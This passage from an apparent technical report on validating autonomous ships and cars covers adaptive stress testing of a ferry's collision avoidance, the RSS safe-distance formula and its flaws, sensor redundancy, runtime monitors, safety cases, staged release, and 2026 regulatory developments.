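Finding no failures is therefore stronger evidence of safety than it would be after an ordinary search, which has no such rule for stopping. But this depends on the model correctly representing how smoothly the ship's behaviour changes. A collision avoidance system that responds to whichever ship it ranks as most dangerous can behave quite differently when a different ship becomes the most dangerous, and a smooth model may miss the few encounters where that matters. The result also covers only the quantities that the testers vary.

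### Other ships that try to cause a collision

Hjelmeland and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to the collision avoidance system of an urban ferry. Their agent controlled another vessel by setting its forward, sideways and rotational acceleration at regular intervals, and it found paths that led to collisions under several reward designs. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, controlling the other vessel this often tends to produce jerky, unrealistic paths in which it continually steers towards the ship under test.

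A later method let the agent choose only a few waypoints for the other ship, which then sailed between them under its own autopilot. This made the paths more realistic, but with one other ship the search found only near-collisions. The co-simulation study extended the method to two other ships.

*Co-simulation* means connecting separate models that exchange inputs and outputs at set times. The test used individual models for the ship's hull, engine, rudder, autopilot and collision avoidance system, and for the wind and current. A manufacturer can supply a model of its component without revealing the program inside. Running the models together matters because parts that work correctly alone can fail in combination. For example, cutting a real ship's power during a turn reduces the flow of water over the rudder, so the ship turns less sharply when it needs to turn sharply.

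The system under test was deliberately simple. It cut the throttle to half and turned to starboard by a fixed angle when another ship was on course to come too close. It could respond to only one ship at a time and picked the one with the highest risk score. The researchers already knew about this weakness, so the experiment tested whether a search could exploit a planted fault.

The agent could give each of the other ships up to five waypoints, with a turn of at most 30 degrees at each. The reward encouraged it to aim for the ship under test early on, and increasingly penalised abrupt changes of direction later. The researchers trained the agent on 100 starting situations from DNV's tool and compared three learning methods, training it five times with each.

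| Learning method | Average share of situations ending in a collision | Range over five trainings | Average training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proximal policy optimisation, with memory of earlier observations | 66.8 per cent | 64 to 69 | 5.4 days |
| The same method without memory | 65.2 per cent | 58 to 71 | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8 per cent | 43 to 57 | 7.1 days |

The study recommends the version with memory because the agent cannot see everything inside the connected models. But that version's average is only 1.6 percentage points higher, and the version without memory did better in three of the five pairs of trainings. With so few trainings, the difference could easily be chance. The results with memory did vary less, which is useful when each training occupies 64 processor cores for most of a week.

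### What the simulated collisions mean

In about a third of the situations, the best method found no collision, but that does not show that the ship under test handled them well. In one, both of the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach it. In another, all three methods failed because no permitted path for the other ships led to a collision. A method can also miss a collision that another method finds. In a situation where the ship under test was much faster than the others, both versions of proximal policy optimisation found no collision, but soft actor-critic caused one by sending another ship out at a wide angle and then turning it sharply.

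The collisions are hard to interpret too. The other ships had no collision avoidance, and nothing in the reward made them obey the COLREG. The study does not identify which collisions a competent navigator could have avoided. It also does not compare the results with those from random waypoints or from ships that keep to their original courses. Some of the 100 situations might have ended in a collision even without the agent, since DNV's tool sets ships up to meet.

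Testers could use co-simulation to check whether a collision was avoidable. They could save the other ships' waypoints, replace the collision avoidance system with a better one and run the encounter again. If the ship then gets through safely, the collision was avoidable. If none of the systems they try prevents the collision, engineers can give it a lower priority.

The researchers did replace the system for a different purpose, changing its starboard turn to a port turn. They tested the new version with an agent trained against the original, and the share of situations that ended in a collision fell from 68 to 19 per cent. The agent had learned to exploit a ship that turns to starboard, so the drop does not show that turning to port is safer. After 10 million more training steps against a mixture of both systems, the agent caused collisions in 55 per cent of situations with either one.

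When a fixed collection of difficult encounters is used to approve new software, an update can appear much safer just because the collection was designed to make the old version fail. The port turn also breaks the COLREG rule for head-on encounters, that both ships should turn to starboard. This test would not have detected the violation because it mainly measured whether the ships collided.

The researchers scored the agent on the same 100 situations they used in training, so none of the scores measures how well it would do in new ones. Another 4 million training steps against the original system raised the score from 68 to 70 per cent, which is two more collisions. The study is good evidence that two coordinated ships can expose the flaw in a system that attends to one ship at a time, but only weak evidence about how the search would perform against a commercial system with no known flaw.

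### A real hull among simulated ships

Testers can also take a real vessel into open water and feed its navigation system the positions of simulated ships, as Feng and colleagues did with virtual cars around a real Lincoln. The vessel's engines, rudder and computers then carry out each manoeuvre in real wind and waves, and a wrong manoeuvre doesn't cause a collision because the other ships are simulated.

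This arrangement suits ships because they respond slowly to commands, and their response varies with the hull and the load. An error of 30 seconds in the modelled time to turn would matter a great deal in the rule 17 encounter. A few runs with the real vessel could reveal such an error, and testers could then correct the model and return to simulation to run the thousands of variations.

The simulated ships bypass the real radar and cameras, so the trial cannot show whether the vessel would detect a wooden boat in rough water. Every encounter still runs in real time. If each takes half an hour, including the return to the starting position, only 16 fit into an eight-hour day. Such a trial can provide useful evidence of how one hull manoeuvres, but not of the collision rate.

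### What the maritime code requires

IMO's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026. According to MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*, it covers large cargo ships that trade internationally and will remain voluntary for at least two years. MarineLink's *MSC 111 Expected to Adopt MASS Code* (2026) lists the draft's separate chapters, including those on the approval process, risk assessment, operational context, system design, software principles and safety of navigation.

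IMO defines a ship as autonomous if its technology is "designed and verified to control actions without human intervention", according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. The IMO code calls for tests with unexpected inputs and does not allow simulation to replace a full-scale trial. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when ashore.

The code is *goal-based*, meaning that it states what a ship must achieve and leaves much of the method open. The goal is a level of safety comparable to that of a conventional ship. This is a sensible way to regulate a changing technology, and it avoids making a set of 22 or 55 encounters the legal definition of safety. But comparable safety means comparable accident rates, and at the assumed rate of one collision per 100 ship-years, nobody could demonstrate that by counting collisions until the ships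 had sailed for 300 ship-years. Until then, an authority has to rely on simulation, trials and the ship's design. Two authorities could reach different decisions from the same evidence, especially about encounters in which the COLREG leaves room for judgement.

IMO plans an experience-building phase, in which countries use the voluntary code and report what they learn. IMO has not yet designed this phase. The Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish a working group to do so at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Work on the binding version of the code is due to continue in 2028. IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and expects it to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

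If 50 autonomous ships, many more than sail today, operated for the four years from July 2026 to July 2030, they would accumulate 200 ship-years. If they had no collisions, the 3/*p* rule would give an upper limit of 1.5 collisions per 100 ship-years, still above the assumed rate for conventional ships. The same ships would have about 200,000 encounters, at 1,000 a year each. If the working group required operators to record those encounters with radar as well as AIS, and to note when and why a person stepped in, testers could learn which situations their simulators lack long before they could draw conclusions from the number of collisions.

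## Arguments and safeguards that stand in for missing tests

Regulators have to decide whether to allow new cars and ships before anyone has such records, so developers look for ways to reduce the test evidence they need. They can prove that a car following certain rules does not cause crashes, give the car several separate ways of detecting danger, or add a simple monitor that stops the car when something goes wrong. Each method replaces some testing with assumptions, and rare failures can occur wherever an assumption is false.

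### A formal rule for keeping a safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of driving rules called *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS). They argued that test mileage cannot establish safety. They expected society to accept at most one death per billion hours of driving by driverless cars. By their estimate, showing that cars meet this standard would take at least 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The 3/*p* rule gives 90 billion miles, so their estimate is, if anything, too low.

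They also doubt that simulation can fill the gap. A simulator might correctly predict the crash rate of one version of the software. If the next version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes.

RSS instead limits what the planner may do. It turns five common-sense principles into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For a car following another vehicle, the minimum safe gap is

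*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The car's speed is *v* and the speed of the vehicle in front is *w*. The car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate by up to *a* during that time. It then brakes by at least *b*, while the vehicle in front brakes by at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle in front.

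Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 5 and *B* is 8. The car behind covers 12.8 metres before braking and 67.6 metres while braking, and the vehicle in front stops in 39.1 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 41 metres.

The proof follows the two vehicles from one safe moment to the next. If the gap becomes too short, the car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this even if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as *B*, so the two reach the next safe moment without touching. The same argument applies to the rest of the trip. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to lane changes, junctions and hidden road users. They choose the definitions so that a car's duties towards different neighbours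 do not conflict the way ship A's did.

As a result, the car does not cause a crash, provided that it perceives its surroundings correctly and the assumptions about other road users hold. It can still be in a crash that another vehicle causes. For example, a car surrounded by traffic in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop another vehicle from swerving into it.

### Where the proof leaves the rare failures

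The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed values. The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
| --- | --- |
| As in the example | 41 metres |
| The vehicle in front can brake at 10 rather than 8 | 49 metres |
| The car can brake at only 4 rather than 5 | 58 metres |
| The car takes a full second to respond | 60 metres |
| The vehicle in front could stop instantly | 80 metres |

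The last row is the safest choice, but cars that always left such gaps would disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values. Some vehicle will eventually exceed whatever values the regulators choose.

The car may also brake less effectively than assumed. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists overheated brakes, wet brakes and cold tyres among the reasons. If the car in the example keeps its 41-metre gap but can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the stopped vehicle at about 26 mph. On a 10 per cent downhill slope with a friction coefficient of 0.1, typical of ice, gravity pulls the car forward as hard as the tyres can hold it back, so no following distance is long enough.

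Koopman and colleagues also found an error in the formula, which compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The car behind it is travelling at 30 metres per second and, after half a second at constant speed, brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The formula gives a safe gap of 21.3 metres, but from that distance the car would hit the lorry about two and a half seconds after the lorry starts braking, while both are still moving. The car needs a gap of 23.5 metres. The original proof assumes that the car behind has the weaker brakes, so the error matters only if engineers allow shorter gaps behind vehicles that brake poorly. An extra equation corrects it.

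Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into small parts, such as flat dry road and icy hill, each with its own values and its own proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right part. If it mistakes black ice for a wet road, it will rely on a proof that covers wet roads but not ice.

RSS also assumes that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not run out faster than a set speed, because otherwise a car could hardly drive down a residential street. If a child runs out faster than that and the car hits them, the car has broken no rule and the proof still holds. The proof shows only that the car is not to blame, which is a weaker claim than that nobody gets hurt.

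The formulas also depend on correct positions and speeds. A car that never detects a mattress in its lane keeps no distance from it. The main proofs concern collisions between road users, so they do not cover driving into deep water. RSS is still useful because it prevents a large class of planning errors and gives testers an exact requirement to use in a failure search, but other methods must address rare perception failures and any hazard outside its definitions.

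### Redundancy and shared causes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy to address perception errors. Suppose a car has two perception channels, and each misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects both channels, the probability is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher. Making each channel ten times more reliable would then lower the probability to about 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for independent failures.

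One design has three subsystems, and the car acts on what at least two of them report. Let *p* be the largest probability that any one subsystem misses a danger, or that it reports one that isn't there. Let *c* be how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. The probability of a dangerous error is then at most 6*cp*². If *p* is 10⁻⁵ per hour and *c* is 1, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of one in a billion. A company can then test each subsystem separately for roughly 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole system for a billion.

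This is a very large saving, but it holds only if there is very little dependence. If *c* is more than about 1.7, the limit exceeds the target. If *c* is 1,000, the limit is 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to think *c* is small but do not measure it.

Their reasons are plausible. Radar works in bad weather but can give false signals from metal objects, which rarely confuse a camera. In fog, a camera tends to miss things, while a laser scanner tends to report things that aren't there. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a similar case for a radar and laser channel that could drive the car safely without the camera, for example when mud covers the lens. Feeding every sensor into one model of the surroundings gives overlapping views but no independence. Sifakis similarly argues, according to 肖, that a car with only one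 kind of sensor cannot guarantee safe perception.

There is also evidence that different sensors can fail for the same reason. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and laser systems may both miss because their software struggles to tell them from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to delayed or frozen data and to errors in the recorded positions of the sensors. Each sensor may then appear to work while the combined picture is wrong. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that neural networks cannot be assumed to be independent even when they use different data sources, though its results do not apply directly to combinations of camera, laser and radar.

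Channels that fail independently within each kind of weather can still tend to fail together overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hour in 1,000 is foggy, that each channel has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a foggy hour, and that neither fails otherwise. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 hours on average, as before. But the probability that both fail in the same hour is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the 10⁻⁸ obtained by multiplying their average failure rates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a statistical model that allows for such dependence. It concludes that separate test targets for each channel could reduce the amount of testing, as long as engineers check that the channels are independent or include the dependence in the model.

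### Testing for independence

To check the 1 per cent figure, engineers could collect failures of one channel and see whether the other failed at the same time. By the 3/*p* rule, they would need about 300 failures without a coincidence to show that at most 1 per cent are shared. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours, or 75 million miles at 25 mph, and supports a joint failure rate of only 10⁻⁶ per hour. Supporting 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 300 million hours. By the same rule, counting joint failures directly would take just as long, so testing for independence in ordinary driving saves no time.

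Some of the evidence is easier to collect. Ordinary cars with human drivers can carry the sensors, so a company can record many hours of data without exposing anyone to driverless software, although someone still has to establish what was on the road. Engineers can also stage conditions that might affect both channels, such as fog, spray or a stationary lorry, and can deliberately delay the data or shift a sensor. These tests are good at finding shared causes of failure, but finding none is reassuring only about the causes someone thought to test.

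More sensors would not have prevented several of Waymo's failures either. The car in San Antonio had apparently detected the flood water, since it slowed down. In Koopman's example, every sensor might correctly detect the construction worker and the stop sign, and the car could still drive off too early. If all the channels feed one planner, adding channels does not protect the car from the planner's mistakes.

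### Monitors that can overrule the driving software

Aircraft designers sometimes put a simple controller alongside a complicated one. The Boeing 777 has a second controller based on the flight rules of the older 747, according to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021). The Simplex architecture is a general version of this idea. Its designers define a set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the system to safety, and the simple controller takes over when the system is about to leave that set. Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller and the switch.

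Even that can be expensive. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took some 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. The larger problem for cars is that the monitor needs to know what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues list three properties it should have:

- Engineers can verify it.
- It does not intervene without good reason.
- It intervenes in time to prevent a crash, over a wide range of conditions.

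They argue that a conventional monitor cannot detect obstacles reliably, avoid needless braking and be simple enough to verify, all at once. Suppose a monitor brakes when more than 10 per cent of the laser measurements ahead come from something close. It will miss a motorcycle that blocks less than 10 per cent of the view. If engineers lower the limit, the car will brake for snowflakes. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles is complicated and may be impossible to verify.

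In an alternative design by Jackson and colleagues, the main software must give the monitor evidence that the path is clear. It selects laser measurements that show a clear path and passes them on with a digital signature from the sensor. The monitor checks that the measurements are genuine, that the measured points are far enough away, and that they are close enough together to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The main software can leave out measurements of snowflakes, but it cannot invent a measurement of clear road. The team built a version for a race car and formally verified the laser check.

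Having the monitor check evidence rather than find it keeps the monitor simple, because checking is much easier. This works only for requirements that the sensor data can directly support. Laser measurements can show that nothing solid blocks the road, but a clear view across flood water does not show how deep it is. Nobody has suggested a simple certificate to show that a construction worker wants the car to stay where it is. The monitor also depends on working sensors and brakes.

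A monitor can restrict the car to a narrower operating domain, for example by keeping it off certain streets or limiting its speed in rain. A narrower domain contains fewer situations, so it needs less testing. Street limits are the easiest to enforce because they require only the car's location. Weather limits are harder, and a limit that depends on recognising an unusual situation brings back the problem of testing for rare events. Koopman (2024) asks who or what enforces such limits, and what happens if nobody can fully know the environment.

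### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good response to many faults at low speed, but it can be the wrong one in the fast lane of a motorway, on a level crossing, in a tunnel with a fire, in rising water or in front of an ambulance. A car that stops too readily can also cause a crash behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor brakes hard for no reason once in 10,000 miles, and that one in 10,000 of those stops leads to a serious crash. The monitor would then cause one serious crash per 100 million miles, which is about the rate for Waymo's whole fleet from all causes.

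The right response therefore depends on the situation. A car with a failing sensor might need to drive slowly to the next exit, which requires enough other sensors to still be working. A ship that stops its engine in a current will drift, so designers have to choose fallback states, which the maritime code requires, to suit particular waters. The fleet-wide halt in Wuhan showed that a response suited to one car can cause a new danger when a hundred cars do it at once.

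Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* reports that in early July 2026 NHTSA raised concerns with developers about automated vehicles that had obstructed emergency services. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that regulators should test what a car does outside ordinary driving, including how an authorised person can overrule it and what remote staff may tell it to do. Such tests would be a useful addition because a crash count would leave out most of the harm from a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine.

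### The safety case

Companies release self-driving cars with gaps in the safety evidence, and they usually judge whether those gaps are acceptable by writing a safety case. A safety case starts with a claim about the car and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence to support it. For flooding, the main claim might be that the car does not enter water deep enough to carry it away. The smaller claims could be that the car detects standing water, that it stops when it cannot determine the depth, and that the company keeps it off roads likely to flood in heavy rain.

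A reviewer can then look for missing steps. For example, a reviewer could have exposed the fault behind the flood recall, without waiting for a flood, by asking Waymo for evidence that its cars stop for standing water of different depths at each speed limit.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020 and sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. The developer is expected to consider long lists of things that could go wrong, but the standard does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles. The lists help because a reviewer can ask about any item the safety case leaves out, but they contain only what their authors thought of.

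Jackson and colleagues compare safety cases with the way engineers assess a skyscraper. Engineers calculate whether a new skyscraper will withstand the forces they anticipate, rather than testing it until it falls down, and other experts examine the argument. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear power stations. Jackson and colleagues accept that the method lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing. It also suits skyscrapers better than cars, because engineers know much more about the forces on a building than about the situations a car may meet.

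A long argument can also be less certain than any of its assumptions. If it depends on 20 assumptions, and an assessor is 99 per cent sure of each and treats them as independent, the assessor can be only about 82 per cent sure that all 20 are true. A car may still be safe if one of them is false, but the calculation shows how hard it would be to justify the 90 per cent prior confidence behind Zhao and colleagues' figure of 69 million miles.

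### Known and unknown hazards

Most of Waymo's recalls concerned cars that did what their software told them to do. *ISO 21448*, published in 2022, is the international standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. An older standard, *ISO 26262*, deals with broken hardware and software bugs. As Koopman and colleagues explain from an early version, ISO 21448 divides situations into four groups:

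- known and safe, such as a pedestrian crossing that the car handles in every test
- known and unsafe, such as deep water on a fast road after Waymo had identified the problem
- unknown and unsafe, such as a worker holding a stop sign before Koopman or anyone else had thought of it
- unknown and safe, such as a carnival float that the car will pass without difficulty.

Developers try to move situations into the first group. When they know a situation is unsafe, they can fix the problem or keep the car away from it. They have to search for the unknown ones with road tests, simulation and failure searches, and decide when to stop. The standard is useful because it makes this search explicitly part of the work. But the size of the third group remains unknown, and a team that has found nothing new for a month may have searched in the wrong places.

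*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* criticises the terms in industry standards for emphasising specifically identified hazards and assuming that a person supervises the vehicle. Without a driver to deal with the third group, the search for its members has to continue after release.

### Staged release and stop rules

In a staged release, a company starts with a few cars in an easy area, often with safety drivers, and adds cars, streets and weather as evidence accumulates. This reduces the harm that occurs between the first failure and the company's response, but not the number of miles it takes to discover a fault.

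Suppose an undiscovered fault causes one serious crash per 10 million miles, and the company needs a week after the first crash to find the cause and stop the cars. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would average another 0.4 crashes in that week, while a fleet a hundred times larger would average another 40.

The company should decide in advance what will make it stop, because after a failure it will have financial reasons to continue. For common events, it can set a limit on the count. Suppose it expects no more than one injury crash per million miles, plans a first stage of 2 million miles, and will pause if it reaches six crashes. At the expected rate, the chance of an unnecessary pause is under 2 per cent. But if the true rate is three times as high, the chance of pausing is only about 55 per cent. A limit of four would catch more unsafe software but also cause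 more unnecessary pauses.

For unlisted situations, a single event should be enough to trigger a response, because waiting for the count to reach a limit is too slow. Waymo restricted its service on the day of the San Antonio flood, but in the autumn it tightened its freeway restrictions only after eight entries into closed lanes. Good monitoring also has to include events without a crash, since counting only crashes would have missed those entries.

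The American regulator, NHTSA, has begun to use a version of staged release. On 30 July 2026 it exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight vehicle standards, the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, by the law firm Hunton, says the exemption lets NHTSA issue operating authorisations that it can update and expand as the technology matures. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, Land Line reports, but it also needs permission from individual states.

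### Who bears the risk

Staged release is still a test on the public. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, pedestrians and other drivers have not chosen to take part, but they bear some of the risk while the company receives most of the immediate benefit.

The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 1,090 deaths in 100 billion miles. Cars that were 20 per cent safer would prevent 218 of them, so postponing those miles by a year would mean more deaths in the meantime. Some supporters conclude that companies have a moral duty to deploy the cars. Koopman disputes this in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, where he regards a reduction in total harm as only the starting point.

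Total deaths can fall even as one group is put in more danger. For example, deaths could fall from 100 to 80 while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to show that their cars cause less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, and also to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. They also expect a computer driver to avoid behaviour that would count as negligent in a person. On that view, a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus has done something wrong, however low its fleet's crash rate.

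Another weakness of the argument from delay is that it assumes the cars are safer. If they were 20 per cent more dangerous, they would cause 218 extra deaths over the same 100 billion miles. The argument is therefore strong for a service with a good injury record but weak for a new system without one. A small first stage is easier to defend for both, because a 20 per cent difference either way amounts to about 0.2 deaths over 100 million miles, and the company may learn whether the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The public should at least be able to see the results, but most robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage.

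### What road rules require

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, and a parallel global technical regulation. Countries still have to apply the rules and approve vehicles under them.

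The parallel regulation requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, to provide a safety case, and to monitor and report after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. In March the Japanese co-chair of the working group told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, GlobalAutoRegs records. The rules therefore depend heavily on the judgement of the people who review the safety case. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation".

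China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026 to replace a 2024 recommendation. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over, but not automated parking. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to IT之家's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施*. Inspectors check the company's safety file and its ability to manage safety, and an independent laboratory then runs confirmatory tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

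Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the Chinese standard has more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules and adds a common set of test scenarios. These scenarios make companies easier to compare, though companies can also tune their software to them. The drafters included 18 vehicle manufacturers, which know the technology well and have an interest in requirements they can meet. The pass mark is demanding in principle, but nobody knows the crash rate of attentive drivers, so inspectors have to judge whether a system meets it mainly from scenarios and the safety file. According to 肖, a draft traffic law would also make manufacturers and importers answerable for violations while the system is driving.

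The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet, only standards for equipment such as brakes and lamps. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. Later that month NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium called ASCEND to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the agency had withdrawn a proposed voluntary evaluation programme in June. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that NHTSA proposed new lighting rules for automated vehicles in October and scheduled a workshop on automated driving for 1 and 2 December.

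NHTSA expects the eventual standards to include objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills. Such tests suit failures that engineers already know about. For example, a laboratory could have an officer stop each new model with a hand signal, have other vehicles block its view of the officer for a few seconds, and check that the car stays stopped. NHTSA would have to add tests as it learned of new failure modes, mostly from cars already in service.
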